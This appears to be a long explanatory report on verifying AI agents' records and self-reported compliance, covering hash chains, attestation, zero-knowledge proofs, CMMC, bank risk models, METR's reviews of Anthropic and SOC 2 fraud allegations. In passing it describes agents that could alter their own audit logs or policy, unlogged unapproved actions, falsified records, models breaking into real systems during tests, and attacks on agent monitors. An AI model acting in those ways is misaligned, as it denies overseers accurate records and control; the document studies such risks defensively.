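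The rewrite fails only if somebody else kept an earlier hash. If the company had sent 527 to its auditor on the day of the last payment, the auditor would notice that the log now ends in 872. Many other sets of payments also end in 527 under the toy rule, but nobody could find such a match with SHA-256. The auditor's copy protects only the entries made before the company sent it, so a company that sends a hash once a month can still rewrite the past few weeks of entries.

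### Public logs

If only one auditor holds the hash, everyone else has to trust that auditor. A *public transparency log* is a list that anyone can read. Its operator can add entries but cannot secretly change existing ones. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

These logs arrange hashes in a tree. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash remains at the top. In a log of a million entries, a reader needs only about 20 hashes to confirm that a particular entry is included.

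A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different readers. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, deals with this by having independent witnesses sign each new version before readers accept it.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing the hashes of agents' records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many parties maintain. It claims only that this can show that a record existed by a certain time and has not changed since. It also warns that if a company runs the log itself, the reader still has to trust the company.

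### Proving which code ran

A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed-off part of a computer that the machine's owner cannot look into or alter. In *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a statement identifying the program it loaded there. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses remote attestation to show a user that a particular guardrail (a program that screens an agent's messages or actions) ran.

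1. The developer publishes the guardrail, along with a program that passes the agent's inputs and outputs through it.
2. The sealed environment loads the published program and records its hash.
3. The developer loads the agent itself, which stays private.
4. A user asks a question, and the program runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a reply.
5. The hardware signs a document containing the program's hash and a hash of the question and reply. The developer never has the signing key.
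6. The user hashes the published program, compares the result with the document, and checks the signature with a key from the hardware's maker.

In the tests, the user's check caught all 10 changes to the guardrail's code and all 200 changes to a signed document or reply. Guardrail checks and replies took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each signed document added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much, but still only about $4.60 a day, compared with 25 cents.

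One version of the guardrail used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and it caught only 54% of the unsafe ones. The 46% it missed would have come with an equally valid proof. Llama Guard also ran on an outside company's servers, so the proof covered only the code that called it, and users had to decide whether to trust its answers. Jin and colleagues say nobody should advertise the system as proof of safety.

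*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies attestation to a whole safety test. Normally, a developer does not want to give an auditor its model, and the auditor does not want to share the test questions because the developer could train the model on them. Instead, both send encrypted files into the sealed environment, which runs the test and publishes only the score, with a signed statement tying it to that model and those questions. When the model later answers a user, another signed statement shows that it is the model that got the score, which stops a developer from testing one model and selling another.

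The prototype ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small Llama model, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text). That is about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary graphics processor, which was also more than 100 times as fast. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost overhead at 21.7 times, but that figure compares the graphics processor with an ordinary CPU that has no sealed environment. They expect the overhead to fall to about 5 times on graphics processors that support sealed environments. In both systems the reader has to trust the hardware vendor, Amazon.

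Attestation can also cover behaviour. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system for agents on supercomputers that attests whether an agent's observed actions stayed within limits derived from its authorised job. This attestation is closer to what a customer wants to know, but its usefulness depends on how well someone translated the job into limits.

### Proving a result without revealing the model

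A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Suppose Ann wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. The friend hides the balls, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again, and Ann says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. The friend is therefore convinced without learning which ball is red.

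A developer can prove that an AI model produced a given output from a given input without revealing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer first publishes a hash of the weights. Each proof is a file that anyone can check later, and it shows that the output came from a model with that hash. The reader does not need to trust a hardware maker, but the method takes a lot of computation.

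South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, gave the first general demonstration of cryptographic proofs for model evaluations. The example that required the most computation was a language model with only 250,000 parameters, which needed a 219-gigabyte key and 2,781 seconds to prove each token. Proving a 500-token answer one token at a time would have taken 16 days, although checking each proof took less than 3 seconds.

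Progress since then has been quick. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion parameters, 28,000 times as many. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run. The paper's own method needs only milliseconds, partly because it reveals the values along a path through the network instead of proving every step. Its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work by layer so that many machines can prove different parts of a model at once. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework with constant proof size and checking time for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

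A company may not need to prove every answer. South and colleagues suggest that it answer immediately and supply proofs later, or only when a user asks. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, a customer who demanded proofs for 60 random answers would have about a 95% chance of catching it.

They also note that an attested evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

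### What exactly somebody approved

Approvals of an agent's actions raise another difficulty because the same action can take many forms. The commands `git push origin main` and `bash -c "git push origin main"` both upload code to a project's main branch, but their hashes differ, so an approval tied to the text of the first would not match the second.

*CAVA* (Wang, 2026) translates each action into a standard description, including the tool, the operation, the systems it touches and whether it is reversible. It then hashes the description and attaches the approval and the receipt to that hash. An auditor can check that the action a person approved matches the one the agent took, even if two systems recorded it differently.

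CAVA scored perfectly on all nine measures in a test of 384 variants of 96 scenarios, while a rule that matched raw text scored zero on seven of them. This is weak evidence of how CAVA would do elsewhere. The test came with the system, Wang's company sells a product built on it, and the raw-text rule had no receipts to check, so it was bound to fail some measures. Wang describes the results as regression evidence for that set of cases, not a claim about all future systems.

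The company also keeps its production translators private, so an outsider can confirm that a receipt is intact but cannot rerun the translation behind it. A wrong translation would also get a valid hash. Even when the translation is right, Wang says, the receipt proves "integrity and binding, not business wisdom".

### Actions missing from the log

The most serious limit of these proofs is that they protect what is in the record and cannot reveal what the company left out.

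Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an agent's log alone cannot support the claim that a person approved every email the agent sent. Suppose the log shows two emails, both approved. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent a third without approval, and nobody recorded it. The log, its hashes, its signatures and any hash given to an outsider are identical in both histories, so nobody can tell them apart by checking the log.

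However, a single counterexample can refute the claim. Zhao gives the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The mail gateway recorded an email to a press address, and the agent's log contained a confirmation from its chat window. But the firm's policy required a separate authorisation server to issue a permission in advance, naming the recipient and the attachment. The server's complete records for the period held no such permission, so the claim was false. To support the claim, the auditor would have to find a matching permission for every email the gateway delivered in the period. This works only if the agent cannot send email by another route.

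*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on real agent software. The researchers made one program write false records in 28 runs and seal them with a hash chain, and the chain verified every time. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

The researchers then kept a second record outside the agent software and compared the two. On one set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered ones. Passing the comparison therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 33, enough to raise a reader's confidence that a record is unaltered from 50% to 97%. A hash chain that passes true and false records alike has a ratio of 1. The researchers made the alterations themselves, one per record, so someone who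 studied the comparison first might avoid detection more often.

Records can also have gaps without any dishonesty. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a popular coding agent, did not record some of the model's tool calls, because it rejected some of the model's replies and saved neither the reply nor the rejection.

The business an agent deals with, such as the bank that handles its payments, is often the natural keeper of the second record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the bank would sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner could read it, and post it to a public log with independent witnesses. In most of the rival schemes Figuera reviews, the signing key belongs to the agent or to the company running it.

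Figuera's scheme has its own gaps. A bank could collude with the company, and an action that touches no participating service leaves no receipt. Figuera also admits that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. A large customer could change that by requiring receipts in its contracts.

### Keeping the agent away from its reporter

An AI agent might be able to edit the program that audits it, which payroll software normally cannot do. A coding agent has permission to change files and run commands. If the governance software runs under the same account, the agent may also be able to change that software's policy file, log and reported evidence. This could happen without malice, for example if the agent deleted the log while clearing disk space.

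The usual remedy is to separate the agent from the reporting component in three ways. Separate processes, preferably on separate machines, prevent a fault in the agent from changing the component's memory. Separate credentials keep the agent from changing the policy or using the key that signs the report. With separate storage, the agent can at most add entries to the log, not change or delete them.

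*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) combines all three in one design. A gateway on another machine holds the policy, the keys and a hash-chained log, and the agent has no credentials for that machine. The gateway can also hold the passwords for outside services and use them only after it approves a call. Kodathala adds that anyone who compromised the gateway's machine would defeat the design.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) divides the work among a planner, a gateway that allows or refuses each step, a component that carries out the allowed steps, and a recorder. Suppose an agent has permission to look up share prices and tries to place an order. The gateway refuses, and the recorder seals the refusal. If the record then shows a trade following from that refusal, the system will not issue a certificate for the run.

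That check would not catch a trade that was never recorded. Rhodes and Kang therefore assume that the company sets up the system so that the record is complete, since cryptography does not guarantee this. To support the assumption, they let only the component that carries out approved steps hold the credentials needed to make changes. In a prototype on one machine, the full setup slowed batches of work by 4.4%.

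Microsoft's toolkit leaves much of this separation to the customer. According to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, the toolkit enforces policy in Python code rather than the operating system, and Microsoft's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers. In a follow-up to the launch post, mosiddi (2026) of Microsoft lists process isolation among the established practices for production systems. But none of the fields Microsoft lists for the evidence file records whether a team isolated its agent, so a deployment could pass strict mode even if its agent had permission to edit the policy.

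Separation also does not protect against the company's administrators, who can usually change the policy, the keys and the storage. Someone has to inspect the deployment to find out who has those powers, because a valid signature does not show how many people could have used the key.

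## The case for independent verification

A company that signs its own report also controls who can use the signing key, so its own account is weak evidence of whether anyone misused the key. Supporters of independent verification apply the same reasoning to the rest of the report. The party that benefits from a passing result usually decides which cases count toward the total, designs the test and writes the description of the result.

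A dishonest company can abuse self-reporting, but the case for independent verification does not depend on dishonesty. Suppose a team assesses 100 controls, of which 50 work, and makes honest mistakes about 10% of them. It wrongly fails 5 working controls and wrongly passes 5 broken ones, so the mistakes cancel out and the score is correct at 50%. The team then rechecks every failure, as most teams would, and corrects the 5 it wrongly failed. Nobody has a reason to recheck the passes, so the score rises to 55% even though every correction was accurate.

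A similar bias affects the denominator, the number of requirements that apply. An engineer may notice that a requirement doesn't really apply when the product fails it, but will seldom consider this when the product meets it. Most of the errors in Microsoft's documents about its toolkit favour the toolkit, such as describing a record without a signature as "signed", though one page apparently understates what the toolkit can do by saying it has no approval workflows.

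If the argument is right, outsiders who later check the same thing should find self-reported scores too favourable more often than too harsh. The gap should also widen when the company has more to gain. Carelessness alone would produce errors in both directions that did not depend on the stakes.

### A defence contractor's 104

US defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified military information have to meet the 110 security requirements in NIST's Special Publication 800-171. The Defense Department turns these into a score by starting at 110 and subtracting points for each unmet requirement:

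score = 110 − (5a + 3b + c)

Here a, b and c are the numbers of unmet requirements worth five points, three points and one point. The weights add up to 313, so a contractor that meets none of the requirements scores −203. The scoring allows a little partial credit. For example, a contractor that uses multi-factor login only for remote and privileged users loses three points instead of five.

The weights keep a coverage score from counting a trivial item as much as a vital one, but they don't help if the contractor fills in the form wrongly. Since late 2020, most of these contractors have had to report a score to the department, usually from a self-assessment. The department's scoring method assigns such a score "low" confidence because the contractor produced it.

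MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, an outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score in the Defense Department's system until eleven months later, three months after it received a subpoena. It settled with the government in March 2025 and admitted these facts.

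A contractor that scores 104 has lost six points, for example by missing two requirements worth three points each. A contractor that scores −142 has lost 252 of a possible 313. The law firm Foley (2025) reports that the consultant found 78% of the required measures missing, so even an unweighted coverage score would have been 22%. MORSECORP also admitted that for three years, up to the month it reported the 104, it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems.

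Nobody could have discovered this from the score alone. The case reached court because a whistleblower sued on the government's behalf, and the whistleblower received $851,000 of the settlement. *For Better or MORSE* (2025), a client alert from another law firm, Crowell, describes the settlement as the first of its kind to rest on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

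The admitted facts do not establish whether the original 104 was a lie, a misunderstanding or wishful thinking. Foley also notes that the settlement does not indicate any breach, so the missing controls may have done no harm. A case that starts with a whistleblower is also very weak evidence of how other contractors behave. Less selective evidence comes from 2019, when the Defense Department's inspector general examined a group of contractors and found that they had not consistently put the required protections in place.

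### What replaced the honour system

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which keeps the 110 requirements and the scoring weights but requires outside assessors for the more sensitive contracts.

| Level | Requirements | Who assesses the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic ones | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The contractor or an accredited outside firm, depending on the contract, every three years |
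| 3 | Those 110 and 24 more | An accredited firm for the 110, then government assessors for the rest, every three years |

At every level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies. A Level 2 contractor that scores at least 88 can get a conditional certificate if almost every requirement it hasn't met is worth only one point, so many small successes cannot make up for a serious failure. The contractor then has 180 days to meet the remaining requirements.

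The programme is being phased in over three years. From 10 November 2025, new contracts could require Level 1 and Level 2 self-assessments. The rule schedules outside certification at Level 2 from 10 November 2026 and at Level 3 a year later, with full application from November 2028. On that schedule, outside certification at Level 2, the stage that matters most for this argument, began less than a month ago. That is too recent to compare certified contractors' scores with their earlier self-assessed scores.

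At Level 1, the department still relies on the contractor's self-assessment, backed by the official's signature and the threat of a case like MORSECORP's.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banking provides a better test, because researchers can compare large numbers of self-reported risk estimates with what later happened.

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. Shareholders usually want the bank to hold less capital, since the same profit on less capital gives them a higher return. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a large bank may use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A formula converts the estimate into a capital requirement. The table applies the formula to a €100 million loan to a large company, assuming the loan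 runs for two and a half years and the bank would lose 45% of it in a default.

| Chance of default the bank reports | Capital the bank must hold |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | €5.6 million |
| 1.0% | €7.4 million |
| 1.5% | €8.4 million |
| 2.0% | €9.2 million |

A bank that reports a 0.5% chance of default for a borrower whose true chance is 1% saves €1.8 million of capital, or about a quarter.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), studied loan-by-loan data from Germany. German banks moved to using their own risk models one portfolio at a time, so for some years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard rules. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that the banks' default estimates for loans under their own models were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual rates. Those loans defaulted more often than the others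 but required less capital.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans they assessed with their own models, so they seem to have known that these loans were riskier. This is evidence against the possibility that their estimates looked biased only because the financial crisis caught every bank by surprise. Behn and colleagues also found more underreporting at banks that had more to gain from it.

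*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) examines large US loans that several banks make jointly. The banks are all assessing the same borrower, so their estimates of its chance of default can be compared directly. Banks with less capital reported lower risks, and the tendency was stronger for larger, riskier and more opaque loans. In the working paper, the difference between banks across whole portfolios was as large as one percentage point. A bank that is short of capital gains most from a low estimate, so the second prediction holds here too.

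The third study concerns trading. A bank's *value at risk* is the daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred, or about 2.5 trading days a year. Regulators multiply this figure by at least three to set the capital requirement for trading. They raise the multiplier, up to four, if the bank's losses exceed the figure too often. A bank that understates its risk can therefore hold less capital immediately, and regulators penalize it only if the losses later arrive.

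*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) followed fewer than 20 very large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2012. When a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its self-reported limit substantially more often in the following quarter. A typical fall (one standard deviation) was followed by more than one extra breach, where an accurate model should produce about 0.6 breaches per quarter in total. Banks understated their risk most often during periods of stress across the financial system, when regulators most needed accurate figures.

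These results also show the limits of outside checking. Banks could use their own models only with a supervisor's approval, so an independent party had already examined the method. The bias came in through the data and borderline judgements, where the banks still had discretion. To find it, supervisors have to compare the estimates with later defaults, as the researchers did. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets these rules internationally, also limited how much a bank can gain from using its own models. Once the committee's reforms are fully in force, those models cannot reduce a bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give.

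### Company accounts with and without an auditor

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows a rough comparison of self-assessment with outside verification, because managers of listed companies must report on their financial controls, but only the larger companies also need an auditor's opinion on them.

Bedard and Graham (2011) used auditors' files to study companies with revenues of up to $1 billion where both the company and its auditor tested the company's controls. Companies test their controls before the auditor arrives, so they had the first chance to find weaknesses. Yet auditors detected about three-quarters of the weaknesses that remained uncorrected, mostly by testing the controls, and companies often rated a weakness as less severe than the auditor did.

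*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) examines small companies that were exempt from the auditor's opinion on their controls between 2007 and 2014. Some of these companies probably had weak controls but reported good ones. Ge and colleagues estimated that the exemption saved the companies $388 million in audit fees. They also estimated that companies with undisclosed weaknesses lost $719 million in later earnings by not fixing them, and that investors were late in marking down these companies' shares by a total of $935 million.

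On these figures, the exemption cost shareholders almost twice as much in earnings as it saved them in fees. The $935 million is a different kind of cost, because it fell mainly on people who overpaid for shares, and the sellers gained. Nobody had audited the exempt companies' controls, so these figures depend on a statistical estimate of which companies had hidden weaknesses.

However, managers who assess their own controls do not always report good news. When the Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed the exemption in 2020, about 40% of the smallest class of filers were reporting that their own controls were ineffective. The risk of prosecution for false certification probably makes such a self-assessment more truthful than a coloured badge that anyone can make.

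### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI developers also assess themselves. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks from its own models, and METR, a donation-funded nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. METR takes no payment from developers for the work, though they give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

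In May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the case for it. It objected to the small sample, framing and coarse questions of a survey on use of the model within Anthropic, which was part of the evidence. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests.

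Anthropic's next self-assessment, the August *Risk Report* (2026), drew two more reviews. In one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

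Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, without checking any system, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither.

METR had much better access for its next assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published two documents on 5 November, the longer of which is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main result, which is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025,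 although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase.

The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares this evidence with what Anthropic had reported in August. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. But METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up research so much that stricter rules apply.

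The two versions of the August report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, differed partly in wording. Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of 2. Privately, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was true of that figure but would also have been true of 1.2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

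*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who concluded from the evidence that the threshold had already been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models.

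In all three reviews, the reviewer accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk but found the supporting evidence weaker, or the trend faster, than Anthropic had reported. This fits the prediction that errors tend to go in the same direction. But the sample is small and covers only one reviewer and one developer, and a reviewer looking for unsupported reassurance will mostly find errors of that kind.

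#### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on the missing material. So readers know that evidence is missing but cannot judge it. They can examine the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR for the rest. METR's main estimate of that trend is 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other reasonable methods give 1.1 to 2.9 times.

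Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Both points seem right. A list of the techniques that doubled Anthropic's rate of progress would be valuable to its competitors, and publishing it could worsen the risk METR was assessing.

Anthropic also controlled some of what METR could examine. It could decline individual requests, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that question. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

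#### A fourth incident

An outside review can be useful before the reviewer has read anything. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have gone online.

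In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set that its search had missed and that contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The first search left out some transcripts, much as the login test left out the VPN. Anthropic found and reported the error itself, which is also evidence of its candor. But it found the missing transcripts while preparing material for an outsider, and might otherwise have kept reporting three incidents.

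### Objections to relying on outsiders

Outsiders tend to look where they already suspect trouble, which makes self-assessment seem worse than it is. Suppose 950 of 1,000 contractors report accurate scores and the other 50 overstate theirs by 200 points, so the average overstatement is 10 points. If investigators follow tips to 40 contractors and find that 30 of them overstated their scores, the average overstatement among those 40 is 150 points. MORSECORP is an example of a case examined because of suspicion. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the bank studies, because they covered ordinary loans whether or not anyone suspected a problem.

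Outsiders also know the system less well. An engineer who built a company's agent may know that it can reach the payment system through an old test account, while an outside auditor may not think to ask about it. METR did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models when it assessed how fast they were improving, so it relied on the company's data and its staff's explanations. Supporters of verification can reply that the engineer's knowledge doesn't help a customer if the engineer has a reason to withhold it. It is probably best for insiders to explain the system and for outsiders to decide what to test.

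The most practical objection to independent verification is its cost. When it wrote the CMMC rule, the Defense Department estimated that a small company would spend about $37,000 per three-year cycle on a Level 2 self-assessment and about $105,000 on outside certification. METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, to answer essentially one question about the company. A customer choosing between ten small vendors of agent software can't expect each of them to go through a review like that.

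Access also creates a security risk, because attackers might steal information about a company's weaknesses from any outsider who can see it. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed the parts of its network that are open to the internet. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

Outsiders also make mistakes. The legal experts who rated AI documentation could disagree by four points out of five, and Target's assessor passed its payment network shortly before the theft. When a company's score differs from an outsider's, that alone does not show who is wrong. Outsiders may even be too strict, because an inspector who is blamed for every missed fault but never for a false alarm will fail too many systems.

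In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges also rejects a comparison that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew with the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

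The point about authority is hard to answer. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, but it kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The point about independence looks weaker than it did when Gyges wrote in September. Seven weeks later, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, METR reported that the company had understated how fast its research was accelerating and had redacted most of the best evidence. (Whether an assessor can be as frank with a company that pays its fees is a separate problem.)

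Outsiders can also test a control directly, which avoids some of the difficulties of reviewing a report. In March, a METR staff member reported finding several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. A successful attack is evidence about a monitor's effectiveness, whatever the attacker's social ties. A failed attack is weaker evidence, since a better attacker might succeed.

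### Scoring the same systems twice

Nobody seems to have had a company and an outsider separately score the same randomly chosen AI agents, though that comparison would do the most to settle whether self-reported compliance is credible.

Tax authorities already do something close to this. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much income people leave out. For 2014 to 2016, it estimated that people failed to report about 1% of their wages, which employers also report and withhold tax from. For income that the IRS gets little or no information about from anyone else, such as the profits of many small businesses, it estimated 55%. Most people report their wages honestly partly because someone else also has a record of them. If the same is true of AI agents, a bank's receipts for an agent's payments might improve self-reporting at a much lower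 cost than an inspection.

For agents, researchers could draw 200 deployments at random from the customers of several vendors. Each company would score its own deployment first. An outsider would then score it on the same list, over the same period, without seeing the company's answer. For each deployment, the quantity of interest is

d = company's score − outsider's score

An average d well above zero would mean that companies score themselves more generously than outsiders do. To find out why, the researchers could tell a random half of the companies in advance that customers will see their scores, and promise the other half that nobody will. Companies in both groups would know their systems equally well, so a higher average d in the first group could only come from the incentive or from chance. If d typically varies by about 15 percentage points from one deployment to the next, 100 companies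 in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points.

The researchers could then test whose scores were more accurate by staging the same attacks on a subset of the deployments and checking which controls held. If the companies' scores predicted the results as well as the outsiders' did, even in the group whose customers would see the scores, paying for routine outside scoring would be hard to justify. If the companies' scores did as well only in the group promised secrecy, companies would know how well their controls work but could not be trusted to tell their customers.

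## Whether paying an outside auditor makes the report honest

A software vendor's SOC 2 report should be better evidence than a badge the vendor made itself, because an accountant from another firm signs it. But the vendor chooses and pays that accountant, and can hire a different one the next year if it dislikes the result.

### How a SOC 2 report is meant to work

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria for these reports. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Every report covers security, and the vendor decides whether to include the other four.

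The vendor and the accountant write different parts of the report.

| Part | Who should write it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's report | The accountant | The signed opinion |
| Management's assertion | The vendor | A signed statement that the vendor's account is accurate |
| System description | The vendor | The service, the technology behind it and the security measures |
| Controls, tests and results | The vendor lists the controls, and the accountant writes the rest | How the accountant tested each control and what happened |

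A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated over a period, usually three to twelve months.

Suppose a vendor states that it cancels a departing employee's logins within one day. For a Type II report, the accountant should get the list of leavers from the payroll system, because the security team's list might omit people whose logins the team forgot to cancel. If 40 people left, the accountant might pick 25 at random and compare each person's last day with the time the login system closed the account. If the vendor was late for four of the 40, the sample has about a 98.5% chance of including at least one of those four. The accountant records any late cancellations as exceptions and decides whether they are serious enough to affect the opinion.

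SOC 2 has no fixed list of controls, so it produces no coverage score. The AICPA attaches "points of focus" to its criteria, but a vendor's controls don't have to address every one. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the vendor and the auditor determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria. This lets a ten-person start-up and a large bank use the same standard, but it also makes the quality of a report depend on the auditor's judgement.

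To protect that judgement, professional rules bar the accountant from owning part of the client or making management decisions for it, and require independence in both fact and appearance. The rules still allow the client to choose and pay the accountant.

### Where the compliance platforms come in

Preparing for a SOC 2 audit used to involve months of spreadsheets and screenshots. Many vendors now use an automation platform that collects evidence, supplies draft policies and introduces the vendor to an auditor.

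Automated collection can improve an audit. An accountant who gets login settings directly from a cloud provider has better evidence than one who gets a screenshot that somebody could have edited. Draft policies are also useful if the vendor changes them to match what it does.

The introduction is riskier because it gives the accountant a reason to please the platform. Suppose an accounting firm earns $4,000 per report and one platform sends it 150 clients a year. If a client leaves after a bad report, the firm loses $4,000 a year. If the platform stops sending clients because too many of them fail, the firm loses $600,000 a year. The platform in this example has much more influence over the firm than any one client does, even though it pays the firm nothing.

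In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy published warnings from accountants that the push for high-volume SOC work might reduce quality and objectivity.

### The Delve allegations

A month later, an anonymous article, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), accused one of these platforms of fraud. Delve, founded in 2023, promised to use AI to make companies compliant in days, and investors had valued it at $300 million. The accusations began in late December 2025, when hundreds of Delve's clients received an email saying that a public spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. The article analyzes the leaked files. Its author works for a former Delve client and wrote it with people at other clients.

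DeepDelver makes these allegations:

- Delve gave each new client a public "trust page" that listed security measures before the client had done any work. At the author's company, the list included a penetration test (a staged break-in) and practice runs at restoring data, neither of which ever took place.
- The platform offered ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that had not happened and a risk assessment with the same ten risks for everyone. A client could accept each item with a click.
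- Delve marked security training, background checks and laptop checks as complete for some employees who had done none of them.
- Draft reports already contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion when the client had not yet supplied a description of its company.
- More than 99% of clients in the preceding six months went through one of two audit firms, which approved the reports without real testing.

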